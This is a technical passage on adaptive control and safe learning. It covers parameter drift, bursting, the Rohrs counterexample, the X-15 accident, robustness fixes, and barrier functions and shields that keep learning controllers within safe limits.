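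Annaswamy and Fradkov report that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the parameter error to go to zero in the standard adaptive systems. They stress that good tracking does not require it, and conclude that safe behaviour "can be assured in real-time prior to reaching the learning goal". This is true if "safe" means bounded, with a tracking error that goes to zero, but the table shows that it is not true if "safe" means keeping x within a fixed limit.

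Excitation is hard to arrange because a designer can choose the command r, but φ usually includes the state, which depends on what the controller has learned so far. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018) correct a common mistake about this in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*. The errors shrink exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on where they start, if φ itself is persistently exciting. If only the command is persistently exciting, the errors still go to zero, but in some regions they can move arbitrarily slowly.

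The one-parameter loop has such a region. With r = 1 and a very large k, the controller holds x close to zero, so x carries almost no information about k. For γ = 1, k takes about 30 time units to fall from 10 to 5, but about 4,800 to fall from 100 to 5. Jenkins and colleagues point out that this also weakens robustness. An exponentially stable system stays within a distance of its equilibrium proportional to the size of the disturbance. The weaker kind of stability does not guarantee that the disturbed system stays bounded.

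### Probing and caution

A controller can create its own excitation by moving the system on purpose. It needs enough of this probing to get information about the system, but too much makes the control worse. In 1960, the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict under the name *dual control*. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the control action has to probe the system to learn about it while being cautious enough to keep it stable.

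Probing a system to estimate an unknown parameter disturbs its output. Suppose an action of size A changes the output by bA, where b is unknown, and each measurement carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. After N trials, the standard error of the estimate of b is 1/(A√N). To reduce it to 0.1, the controller can use 100 probes of size 1 or 10,000 probes of size 0.1. The squared disturbances to the output add up to 100b² either way. Smaller probes reduce the largest disturbance but leave b uncertain for longer, so they are worthwhile only if the system is safe in the meantime.

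*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that certainty-equivalent controllers do not explore, so their learning is purely passive. They use past observations, while a dual controller also takes into account what it will observe as a result of its next action. The regulator that starts at x = 0.01 is a passive learner in this sense, because it learns about the parameter only from the data produced as x runs away.

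In some problems, a controller can ignore the value of information and still be optimal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restates Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem that, for linear systems with a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when control actions cannot affect the remaining uncertainty about the state, as measured by its covariance. When unknown parameters count as part of the state, actions usually do affect that uncertainty, because a larger signal reveals more about the parameter that multiplies it.

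A fully optimal dual controller would have to plan over everything it might learn, which is rarely practical. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), for instance, describes its controllers as suboptimal solutions to dual control problems. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that most adaptive control therefore puts stability first, then parameter estimation, and optimality last.

### Assumptions behind the proof

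The cancellation in the derivation requires everything about the system except the value of a to be modelled accurately. The designer must know the structure of the equations and the sign of the control's effect, and disturbances and unmodelled dynamics must be negligible.

The sign of the control's effect matters most in this example. Suppose the real system is dx/dt = 3x − u, so each action has the opposite of its expected effect. As k grows, the controller pushes x away from zero harder, and a larger x makes k grow faster. From x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0 with γ = 1, both x and k become infinite at about t = 0.62. A universal regulator for an unknown sign exists, but it is not simple, according to the University of Illinois notes.

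If the controller measures only an output and not the whole state, the standard proofs require the designer to know more about the system's structure than the form of its equations. The designer must also know roughly how many lags separate the action from the output. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that designers need more elaborate update laws when there is more than one lag. The system must also have no hidden internal motion that grows while the output looks perfect.

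The unknown parameters must also enter the equations linearly. In the derivation, the effect of a wrong k is exactly (k − k*) times a measured signal, and the update law can cancel a product of that form. In a neural network, the effect of a wrong weight in an inner layer also depends on the unknown correct weights, so generally no update law can cancel it. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe solutions for effects that are convex or concave in the parameters. Many neural-network controllers with stability proofs adjust only the outer layer, and very few proofs cover learning in the hidden layers.

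The derivation also treats time as continuous, while software updates parameters in steps. If both equations advance in steps of length h, the change in V at each step is

−hx² + (h²x²/2)[(a − k)² + γx²]

The second term comes from the finite step, and V rises when h[(a − k)² + γx²] exceeds 2. For a = 3, x(0) = 1, k(0) = 0 and γ = 1, a step of 0.2 still brings x to zero, but x peaks at 4.40, above the continuous-time bound of 4.12. With a step of 0.3, k jumps to 12.8. At that gain, the next correction reverses the sign of x and nearly doubles its size. Because k can never decrease, x diverges. Raising γ to lower the peak makes this problem worse.

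*Discrete-Time Adaptive State Tracking Control Schemes Using Gradient Algorithms* (2023) notes that, for adaptive state tracking in discrete time, nobody had shown that an update law can keep a function of the tracking error and the parameter error from increasing. Existing stability proofs for discrete-time adaptive controllers use other arguments.

The argument fails under a disturbance, even in continuous time. If a force d acts on the system, dV/dt becomes −x² + xd, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d. As long as the disturbance keeps x away from zero, dk/dt = γx² stays positive, so k slowly grows without limit while x stays small, which is called parameter drift. In this idealised system a larger k only holds x closer to zero, but a real system has lags that the equation omits, and a high enough gain can make it unstable.

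## How adaptive controllers with stability proofs became unstable, and the repairs

By 1980, control theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many lags separate the control action from the output, and most ignored disturbances. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that no real machine meets these conditions, because every machine has fast internal behaviour that the equations leave out (*unmodelled dynamics*) and picks up some disturbance, even if only mains hum. They showed that, with unmodelled dynamics present, either a badly chosen command or a small disturbance could destabilise a controller that had a valid stability proof.

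### The Rohrs counterexample

The designer in their example thinks the system has one lag, with the transfer function 2/(s + 1). A transfer function describes how a system strengthens or weakens a sine wave of each frequency ω, and how far it delays it, once iω replaces s. The real system is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor adds two hidden modes that decay about fifteen times faster than the lag the designer knows about. At low frequencies this factor is almost exactly 1, so a test with slow signals would not reveal it. The controller adjusts two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output, to make the system behave like the reference model 3/(s + 3).

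With the starting gains, the frozen loop is stable, and the denominator of its transfer function is s³ + 31s² + 259s + 527. At s = iω this equals

(527 − 31ω²) + iω(259 − ω²)

The imaginary part is zero when ω is the square root of 259, or 16.1 radians per second. The real part is negative there, so a sine wave at that frequency comes out inverted, with a lag of 180 degrees. The feedback gain changes only the number 527, so this critical frequency does not depend on the gain. The frozen loop itself becomes unstable when that number reaches 31 × 259, or 8,029, which happens when the feedback gain has grown from its starting value of 0.65 to about 17.

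The stability proof holds only if the phase lag stays within 90 degrees at every frequency. A first-order system always meets this condition, but the hidden modes can add as much as 180 degrees of lag. Rohrs and colleagues simulated the effect of this extra lag.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 seconds |
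| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output looks settled while a gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | The same, by drift |

The runs at 16.1 radians per second fail because of *phase reversal*. The update law multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the products. When both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the products do not average to zero, so the adjustment grows steadily and feeds a growing wave back into the loop. The loop inverts that wave, so a correction that should reduce the error increases it. In the first run, the output grew slowly until the total gain around the loop passed 1, then grew very quickly. The two parameters were still well inside the region where the linearised system is stable.

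At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133 degrees, and the wave does not reinforce itself in this way. But under the sign test for slow adaptation, any lag above 90 degrees counts against stability, so a 20-second run without visible instability is weak evidence that this command is safe.

The same frequency is harmful when it arrives as a disturbance. The controller may find gains that reduce the error caused by a sine wave in the command, but no gain can remove a sine wave that enters at the output from outside. The error therefore persists, its product with the measured signal keeps a nonzero average, and the feedback gain drifts towards 17. Rohrs and colleagues found that this happened at every disturbance frequency they tried, and that the time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that the loop failed to suppress. In another run, they made the hidden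 modes slower and less damped and cut the disturbance to 0.1 sin 8t. The gain drifted more slowly but had less far to go (about 4.4, by the same calculation as above), and the system failed after about the same time.

The report concluded that existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. The milder journal version (1985) recommends them only where a "safety net", such as a switch to a known stable backup controller, can guarantee stable control.

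In a commentary printed after the journal paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two gains, so a disturbance can push them along a line of pairs that fit equally well until they reach values where the hidden modes matter. A sine-wave command determines both gains, and Åström argued that the problem disappears if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude large enough. When the command is not informative, the designer can add a test signal or stop adapting, on the principle "don't fit a model to bad data". In the paper, however, Rohrs and colleagues note that their destabilising commands already meet the usual definition of sufficient excitation. The excitation must also be at low frequencies, where the designer's model is accurate, and strong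 enough to outweigh the disturbance.

### Parameter drift by hand

The one-state regulator from the last section drifts in the same way. With a constant disturbance d, it becomes

dx/dt = (a − k)x + d

dk/dt = γx²

Let g = k − a be the margin by which the gain exceeds the minimum needed for stability. Once g is positive, x settles quickly to about d/g. Substituting this into the update law gives dg/dt = γd²/g², so g³ grows at the constant rate 3γd², and after a time t

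(k − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t

Suppose hidden dynamics make the loop unstable when k − a reaches 10. With γ = 1, this happens at about t = 1,300 if d = 0.5 and at about t = 33,000 if d = 0.1.

Until the failure, the system appears to be improving. With d = 0.5, x falls from about 0.12 at t = 100 to 0.06 at t = 670 and 0.05 just before the failure. After the failure, x grows, which makes k rise faster, and this update law can never lower k.

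Cutting the disturbance to a fifth makes the failure take 25 times as long to appear, so a test in a cleaner laboratory must run much longer to reveal it. Watching k helps more than watching x, but k is also misleading because it changes more slowly over time. The margin covers the first half of the distance to 10 in an eighth of the time. A tester can shorten the experiment by making the disturbance larger. With d = 5, the failure comes at about t = 13. This works only if the larger disturbance does not change the system in some other way, such as by driving a motor to its limit.

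Even a disturbance that fades to zero can make the gain grow without limit. Nguyen constructs one in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*. By t = 5,000, the state x has fallen to about 0.03, but the gain has reached a magnitude of about 190 and is still growing. The state shrinks so slowly that the sum of its squares grows without limit.

### Bursting

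Many update laws can lower a gain as well as raise it, so drift can cause *bursting* rather than permanent failure. In bursting, long quiet periods alternate with sudden large errors.

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very simple example in discrete time. The controller wants x to equal a target r, and the system has a constant disturbance d that the controller's model omits:

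x(t+1) = (θ₀ − θ(t)) x(t) + d + r

Here θ₀ is the true parameter and θ the estimate. Because the model has no d, the learner fits the disturbance by changing θ. The coupled system has a resting point at x = r and θ = θ₀ + d/r, where the output matches the target even though the estimate is wrong by d/r. If we freeze the estimate there, the loop multiplies any deviation in the output by −d/r at each step. For a target of 2 and a disturbance of 1, the factor is −0.5, and deviations die out. If an operator lowers the target to 0.9, the factor becomes −1.11, so deviations change sign and grow at each step. Adaptation slightly lowers the disturbance the loop can tolerate. With Åström's step-size settings and a target of 1, the resting point becomes unstable when the disturbance exceeds about 0.95, compared with 1 when the estimate is frozen.

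España and Praly's *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems* (1993) traces what happens next in an almost identical system. With a target of zero, their update law adds x(t)x(t+1)/(1 + x(t)²) to θ.

1. In the quiet phase, successive values of x are small and have the same sign, so their product is positive and θ creeps upwards.
2. When θ exceeds θ₀ by more than 1, x starts to alternate in sign and grow.
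3. The product of successive values is now negative, and it is large because x is large, so θ falls quickly.
4. The loop is stable again, x shrinks, and the creep resumes.

If θ starts at θ₀, the quiet phase lasts about 2.3/d² steps, or about 230 steps for d = 0.1 and 23,000 for d = 0.01. The burst corrects the parameter error that caused it, so an engineer who inspects the controller afterwards may find nothing wrong with its settings.

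According to España and Praly, the control theorist Brian Anderson first showed in 1985 that adaptive systems can produce such explosive but bounded episodes, and suggested that uninformative commands were the cause. In their own analysis, stability depends on the ratio of the target to the disturbance. When the target is larger than the disturbance, the desired resting point is stable. When it is smaller, the system may oscillate or burst, and if the two also have opposite signs, some paths grow without limit. When a regulator holds a machine near zero with only slight disturbances, both numbers are close to zero, so a tiny change in either can move the system from good behaviour to bursting.

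Bursts can also come from noise in the parameters. Sensor noise enters an adaptive controller's gains through the update law, so Åström examines a linear system whose coefficient fluctuates randomly around the stable value −1. If this fluctuation has strength r₁₁ and independent outside noise has strength r₂₂, the variance of the state x settles at r₂₂/(2 − r₁₁). At r₁₁ = 1.9 the variance is twenty times what it would be with a fixed coefficient, and from r₁₁ = 2 upwards it is infinite, even though the average coefficient stays at −1. Most of the time x is small, and the variance comes from rare, very large excursions.

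In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) proves that bursting can occur with any estimator that finds the true parameters when given exact, varied data and that changes its estimates at a limited speed. A better update law within this class therefore cannot rule it out. During a quiet period, the measured signals are small, so even a tiny disturbance can make the data exactly match wrong parameter values, which the estimator then learns. When the signals become large again, the error jumps to the size of the signal times the error in the parameters. In the worst case, this jump depends on how wide a range of parameters the designer allows, and shrinking the disturbance does not reduce it.

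In Tsakalis's simulation, a disturbance of at most 0.5 acts like extra stabilising feedback for 85 time units. The controller compensates by moving its feedback gain from a stabilising value of −1 towards a destabilising value of 4. Then the disturbance stops, the command rises, and the output bursts. The cycle repeats every 100 time units, and the bursts do not disappear as the controller keeps adapting.

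### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, when a NASA X-15 rocket plane crashed, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. In the full history of the accident, adaptation played a smaller and later part than is commonly believed. Nguyen repeats the common view that unstable adaptation contributed to the crash.

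The plane's controller, the MH-96, was older than the Lyapunov proofs and used a simpler rule. A high gain gave the pilot crisp control in thin air, but too high a gain made the plane oscillate. The MH-96 therefore raised its gains until it detected oscillation in a certain frequency band, then lowered them, keeping them as close as it could to the edge of instability. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* that pilots generally rated this plane as highly as the two X-15s with fixed-gain systems, or higher, especially during re-entry.

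Dydek and colleagues reconstruct the flight from radio transcripts. At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and Adams switched to backups. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre went too far, and the plane's heading began to drift. When the plane reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, its nose pointed 15 degrees to the right. The drift continued until the plane was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, in an inverted dive. The MH-96 began a sustained oscillation only after this recovery, and the oscillation prevented any further recovery. The plane broke up at about 65,000 feet.

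So the adaptive controller probably removed the last chance of saving the aircraft, but it does not by itself explain how the plane entered a spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, point to failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments, and to oversights in the design of the interface between pilot and machine. These failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the plane's motion. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports two recommendations from the accident board, neither of which concerns the adaptive controller: a heading display in the ground control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo.

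Dydek and colleagues also simulated the accident. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two combined pitch and roll surfaces, and the simulated plane drifted, dived, spun and oscillated much as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The 80% figure is an assumption, so the match shows that such a fault would have been enough to cause the accident, but other faults might have been too. The simulated plane survived the same fault when it used a modern controller that they designed with a stability proof. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller, but a test of one fault in one model is too little evidence for that, particularly since misread instruments may have been part of the cause.

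### Repairs and their costs

Control theorists have several standard ways to stop drift. The table applies four of them to the regulator above, with a = 3, γ = 1 and d = 0.5. Without a repair, the gain passes the danger point k − a = 10 at about t = 1,300.

| Repair | New rule | Where k − a stops | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Do not update while x is below 0.1 in size | 5 | How large disturbances can be |
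| Projection | Never let k exceed 9 | 6 | The range in which a lies |
| Leakage | dk/dt = x² − 0.01k | 2.2 | Roughly where k should be in quiet periods |
| Normalisation | dk/dt = x²/(1 + x²) | It does not stop | Nothing extra |

A *dead zone* prevents the learner from fitting small errors that may be only noise. In this example, drift stops when x falls to the threshold δ, which happens at k − a = d/δ. If the disturbance is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the gain rises toward a margin of 15 and the loop fails at 10. A larger threshold protects against larger disturbances but allows larger errors. España and Praly find that, in their system, the threshold must be at least the sum of the disturbance and the target to guarantee that the parameter stays in the stable range. In Tsakalis's simulation, a dead zone of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts, but the error came close to 2 when the command was large,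 because the controller had stopped correcting the parameters.

A dead zone also fails when the true parameters move. If the machine changes slowly while the signals are quiet, the data don't show the change. When large signals return, the old estimate is wrong and the error bursts, even without a disturbance.

*Projection* keeps the parameters inside a region chosen in advance. Limiting how far an update may move a deployed model is a simple form of projection. In the regulator, a cap of 9 on the gain works for any a between 0 and 5, since the final margin then lies between 4 and 9. If a could be anywhere from 0 to 12, no cap would work, because the gain would have to exceed 12 to stabilise one possible machine and stay below 10 to avoid destabilising another.

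Projection alone does not stop drift within the allowed region. Tsakalis's bursting controller already used projection, but its region included destabilising values. Tsakalis then added a procedure that uses the data and an assumed noise limit to rule out parameter values, so the region shrinks as data accumulate. This suppressed later bursts without the dead zone's lasting error, but the first burst still occurred because the controller had little data by then. If the noise exceeds the assumed limit, the procedure can rule out every value and has to start again.

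*Leakage* pulls each parameter back towards a default value, here zero. This counters drift but also erodes settings that the controller still needs. Suppose the regulator has finished a transient with k = 6.16 and no disturbance remains. Without leakage, k would stay there and x would stay near zero. With leakage of 0.01k, the gain decays as 6.16e^(−0.01t) and falls below a = 3 after about 72 time units. The system is then unstable, but x is so small that k keeps falling. If x is 0.001 at that moment, it climbs to about 0.6 over the next 20 to 25 time units before the update law raises the gain again. Smaller bursts follow, and x finally settles at a permanent error of √(0.01a), or 0.17.

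The leak therefore causes a burst in a system that had no drift. España and Praly cite a 1989 study by Rey, Bitmead and Johnson that found the same effect in a system that had not burst before leakage was added. Designers can reduce the problem by making the leak proportional to the error, so that it fades when the error is small, or by switching it on only when the parameters exceed a known limit.

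*Normalisation* divides each update by a number that grows with the size of the signal, so that a large signal cannot cause an enormous step. It does almost nothing against drift, because drift happens when the signal is small and the divisor is close to 1. In the regulator, it delays the failure by about ten time units out of 1,300. In España and Praly's system, it keeps the parameters from changing too much during a burst, so the state comes back and the cycle can start again.

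Normalisation can let x grow much larger when the system starts out unstable. With a = 3 and γ = 1, starting from x = 1 and k = 0, x peaks at 3.16 under the original regulator. Under the normalised law, x peaks at about 127, because k can rise by at most 1 per unit of time, however large x becomes.

Adding excitation addresses the cause that Åström identified. The added signal disturbs the output, as all probing does. It must also be stronger than a disturbance whose size the designer may not know, and slow enough not to excite the hidden modes.

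Nguyen observes that all robust modifications of this kind give up exact tracking. In Nguyen's simulation of an unstable system under very fast adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilises the standard controller. Nguyen's modified update law tolerates a delay of up to 0.28 seconds, but the output settles at 1.5 when the command is 1.

### Later proofs with projection

In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (2011), Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a controller with projection stays bounded despite a certain class of unmodelled dynamics, whatever the initial state. Earlier proofs bounded the state and the parameters together, an argument that failed when the disturbance could grow with the state. Projection bounds the parameters first, regardless of the state. The analyst can then treat the parameters as time-varying coefficients with known bounds in a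 linear system and find a Lyapunov function that includes the hidden state.

The controller must be able to measure the whole modelled state, the true parameters must lie in the allowed region, and the hidden dynamics must be weak enough. Matsutani and colleagues derive a sufficient condition in which doubling the range of the feedback parameters halves the permitted strength of the hidden dynamics. A designer who allows for more uncertainty about the machine can therefore tolerate less error in the form of the equations.

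For delays, their condition is even stricter. It essentially requires the machine to be stable without any control, which excludes the regulator with a = 3. The theorem also guarantees only boundedness, so the state may still exceed the level at which the equipment breaks.

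## Keeping a system within safe limits while it learns

If a machine fails when x passes 2, its designer needs a guarantee that x will not pass 2 from the first moment of learning. One approach is to calculate how large a learning controller's error can get. Another is to check every action before the machine carries it out and replace any that could take the state past the limit.

### Neural networks with stability proofs

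The regulator in the earlier sections had one unknown number. In an aircraft or a robot arm, the unknown part is often a whole function of the state, such as drag or friction, and designers use a neural network to approximate it. Suppose

dx/dt = f(x) + u

where f is unknown. The simplest network computes a fixed list of features φ(x) and learns only the weights θ that combine them. Even the best weights θ* leave some error, so f(x) = θ*ᵀφ(x) + q(x), where the approximation error q is never larger than some number E.

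The controller subtracts its estimate of f and adds a correcting term, so u = −cx − θᵀφ(x). The update law is dθ/dt = γxφ(x). With V = x²/2 + |θ − θ*|²/(2γ), the weight errors cancel just as the gain error did for the regulator, which leaves

dV/dt = −cx² + xq(x)

If the network could match f exactly, q would be zero and x would converge to zero. Otherwise V is certain to fall only while |x| is above E/c. Closer to zero V can rise, and the weights can drift as the regulator's gain did under a constant disturbance. Designers therefore add projection or leakage. If projection keeps θ within a distance M of θ*, x ends up in a band around zero whose half-width is at most

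√((E/c)² + M²/γ)

With E = 0.2, c = 2 and M = 3, this is 0.32 for γ = 100 and 0.14 for γ = 900, and no γ brings it below 0.1. The first term comes from what the network cannot represent, and the second allows for bursts caused by weight errors. A larger network reduces E but has more weights, which can increase M.

The bound E holds only where the network can fit f. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024) notes that the network's inputs must therefore stay in a bounded region at all times. The proof relies on the network's accuracy to keep the state in that region, but the Lyapunov function prevents this argument from being circular when the region is large enough. Starting from x = 1 with γ = 100, x can never exceed √(1 + 0.09), about 1.04, so the network only has to fit f up to that value.

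In a deep network, the update law can no longer exactly cancel the effect of errors in the inner weights. Recent update laws, many of them from the control theorist Warren Dixon's group, still adjust every layer. The difference between the best network's output and the current network's can be written as a gradient times the weight error, plus a remainder that grows roughly with the square of that error. The update law cancels the gradient term, but the remainder adds to q and widens the band.

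*System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) combines projection and leakage with corrections summed over stored data points, so the controller can keep learning from old data when new data are uninformative. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025) uses a Lyapunov function that includes the weight errors of every layer. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random noise to the weight updates to encourage exploration and proves a probabilistic version of the band result.

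To use such a theorem for the limit |x| ≤ 2, a designer needs numbers for E and M. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that good weights exist for a large enough network, but it gives no value of E for a particular network and an unknown f. Without those numbers, the proof shows that a band exists but not that it lies inside the limit.

### L1 adaptive control

Raising the adaptation rate γ narrows the band and lowers the peak, but it also makes ordinary adaptive controllers less tolerant of delay. L1 adaptive control separates the speed of estimation from the speed of action. *L1-GP* (Gahlawat, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes its three parts. A predictor simulates the desired behaviour. An adaptation law compares the prediction with the measured state and quickly estimates the total discrepancy. The control law then passes this estimate through a low-pass filter, which removes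 its fast components, and cancels what remains.

The system dx/dt = 3x + u should behave like dx/dt = −x, so the discrepancy is 4x. Suppose the controller estimates this discrepancy perfectly and instantly, then passes the estimate through a filter that responds at rate ω. Starting from x = 1, the results are as follows.

| Filter rate ω | Largest x | Delay between command and action that makes the loop unstable |
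|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.62 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.015 |

The estimation is equally fast in all three rows, so the trade-off between a low peak and tolerance of delay depends only on the filter, which the designer can choose before the controller runs. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021), in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models*, prove that the real system stays within a calculable distance of an idealised one, including during the transient, and that this distance shrinks as the controller samples faster.

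The designer still needs prior knowledge. If we replace the 3 in this system with an unknown number a, the loop is stable only when ω exceeds a, so designing the filter requires knowing an upper limit on a. For a general unknown function, Gahlawat and colleagues assume a known limit on how steeply it can change.

An L1 controller on its own also does not build a lasting model, because it estimates only the current discrepancy. To learn one, Gahlawat and colleagues add a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to data and gives an error range at every point. In their simulations, when the unknown part of the system changes, the L1 controller compensates until the learned model reflects the change.

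### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h(x) is at least zero exactly when x is in the safe set. (This h is not the correction in the first section's update law.) The system stays in the safe set if the controller always ensures that

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

for some positive number α. Far from the boundary h is large, so the state may approach the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted speed of approach shrinks with it, and at the boundary h may not decrease at all. In discrete time, the equivalent rule is that h may lose at most a fixed fraction of its value at each step.

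A *safety filter*, or *shield*, is a program that applies such a rule to each action a controller proposes. It leaves actions that pass unchanged and replaces the others with ones that pass. Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* that the rule also helps outside the safe set, where h is negative, because the same inequality forces h back up towards zero.

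The function has to leave the controller at least one permitted action in every safe state, so a simple limit on position can be inadequate. A train moving at 30 metres per second one metre before its stopping point has not passed the limit, but no brake can stop it in time. For a train at position x with speed v, guaranteed braking rate B and stopping point e, a suitable choice is h = e − x − v²/(2B), because v²/(2B) is the train's braking distance.

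### Acting safely under every plausible model

A barrier function needs a model of the system, but a learning controller starts without a good one. The usual remedy is to keep a set of all the models consistent with the data so far and take only actions that are safe under every one of them. As more data arrive, the controller discards models that no longer fit.

Take the regulator dx/dt = (a − k)x with the limit |x| ≤ 2, and let h = 4 − x². Then dh/dt = 2(k − a)x², and with α = 1 the barrier condition becomes

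k ≥ a − (4 − x²)/(2x²)

If the designer knows only that a lies in [0, 5], the filter has to use a = 5. Suppose the controller then measures dx/dt at x = 1 with an error of at most 0.5, and the result fits a = 3. The range of possible values shrinks to [2.5, 3.5], and the filter can use a = 3.5.

| x | Smallest gain allowed, a in [0, 5] | Smallest gain allowed, a in [2.5, 3.5] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No restriction on positive gains | No restriction on positive gains |
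| 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Without a filter, x rises from 1 to a peak of 3.16 under the regulator with a = 3 and γ = 1. With the filter for [0, 5], x never rises above its starting value. With the filter for [2.5, 3.5], x climbs to 1.4, which is still safe, before it falls.

The stricter filter also slows learning. The regulator's own gain, k, takes about 3.7 time units to reach 3 under the wide set and 1.7 under the narrow one, because the update law raises k more slowly when x is smaller. Measurements taken near x = 0 are also less informative. A measurement with an error of 0.5 determines a to within 0.25 at x = 2, but only to within 5 at x = 0.1.

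### When the true system is outside the set

Now suppose the set is [2.5, 3.5] and the true a is 3.6. If the controller applies only the smallest gain the filter allows, x settles at 2.24, beyond the limit. If the true a is 4.5, x starts at 1, passes 2 after about 0.47 time units and keeps growing. The barrier calculation is correct for the values of a in the set, but the true value is outside the set in both cases.

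Whether the controller gets a warning depends on why the set is wrong. If a was 3 when the controller collected its data and then rose to 4.5 because a part failed, any new measurement above x = 1 contradicts the old set. The controller can then return to the range [0, 5] and apply a gain of 5, which brings x back down. If instead the measurement error is larger than the designer assumed, new data can be consistent with the wrong set, and the system may exceed its safe limit before the data show that the set is wrong.

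Ohnishi and colleagues study systems whose dynamics change over time, such as a robot with a fading battery or a failing motor. They state that safety violations are then inevitable, and they prove only that the system returns to safety under certain conditions. They treat the estimate of the dynamics as part of the state, so their proof covers the learning system and its environment together. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor and on a real brushbot, a small robot that moves by vibrating its brushes.

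### Collecting data without leaving the safe set

A controller that takes only actions already known to be safe may never gather the data it needs to relax its limits. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) solve this by combining pessimism about safety with optimism about information. Their controller looks for a plan that stays safe and returns to a known safe region under every model in its set of possible dynamics, and reaches a poorly understood state under at least one of them. If the system reaches that state, the controller collects data there. If the system ends up far from where the optimistic model predicted, the gap also provides information about the dynamics.

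Their theorem guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that the system satisfies its constraints at every step and that exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. The system never has to be reset to a starting point. Their algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as much as its task requires, and a second theorem shows that the algorithm's final performance is close to the best achievable over a fixed planning horizon.

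In simulations of a drone and a racing car, SageDynX had about a tenth of the cumulative error of two alternatives, one that never learned online and one that explored first and optimised later. Computing a sequence of control actions for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

The guarantee requires bounded noise, a starting region where a known controller is safe under every model, and a known limit B on the complexity of the true dynamics, measured by a norm in a function space. The method cannot find a safe way of operating if the only route to it passes through unsafe ones.

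The amount of data required is another obstacle. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples any such method needs. For one common family of functions, this bound includes the factor (B/tolerance)^(n/ν), where n is the number of state variables and ν measures smoothness. With B ten times the tolerance and ν = 2.5, the factor is about 250 for six state variables, as in the drone, and 10²⁴ for sixty. Methods of this kind therefore suit machines with few state variables, unless the designer knows much more about the structure of the dynamics.

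### Adaptive shields

Engineers often do know that structure. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let an expert write the system's equations with unknown constants, and then prove the shield safe for every value of those constants within given bounds. The proof is done before deployment, so during operation the shield only has to tighten the bounds and check a formula.

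In one example, a train's actual acceleration is an unknown linear function of the commanded one, so the shield starts with a cautious estimate of the braking rate. At 30 metres per second, a train with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared needs 900 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.9, the distance falls to 500 metres, and the train may brake 400 metres later.

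Each tightening of the bounds relies on noisy data, so it may be wrong. The shield starts with a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designer will accept, and subtracts the risk of each new bound from it. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps protecting the system with the existing bounds. Averaging many measurements before setting a new bound makes it tighter for the same risk. With 100 independent measurements, the allowance for noise is a tenth of what it is with one.

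The learning agent could bias these statistics by selecting favourable measurements. Feng and colleagues therefore let the agent decide when to use measurements and how to weight them, but hide the measured values until it has decided. The shield also never uses the same measurement in two control cycles, since the first use may have influenced which states came next.

The experiments tested the shields on simulated reinforcement learning tasks. In the table, the fixed shield is the same shield with its learning turned off, and the returns are average scores after training.

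| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
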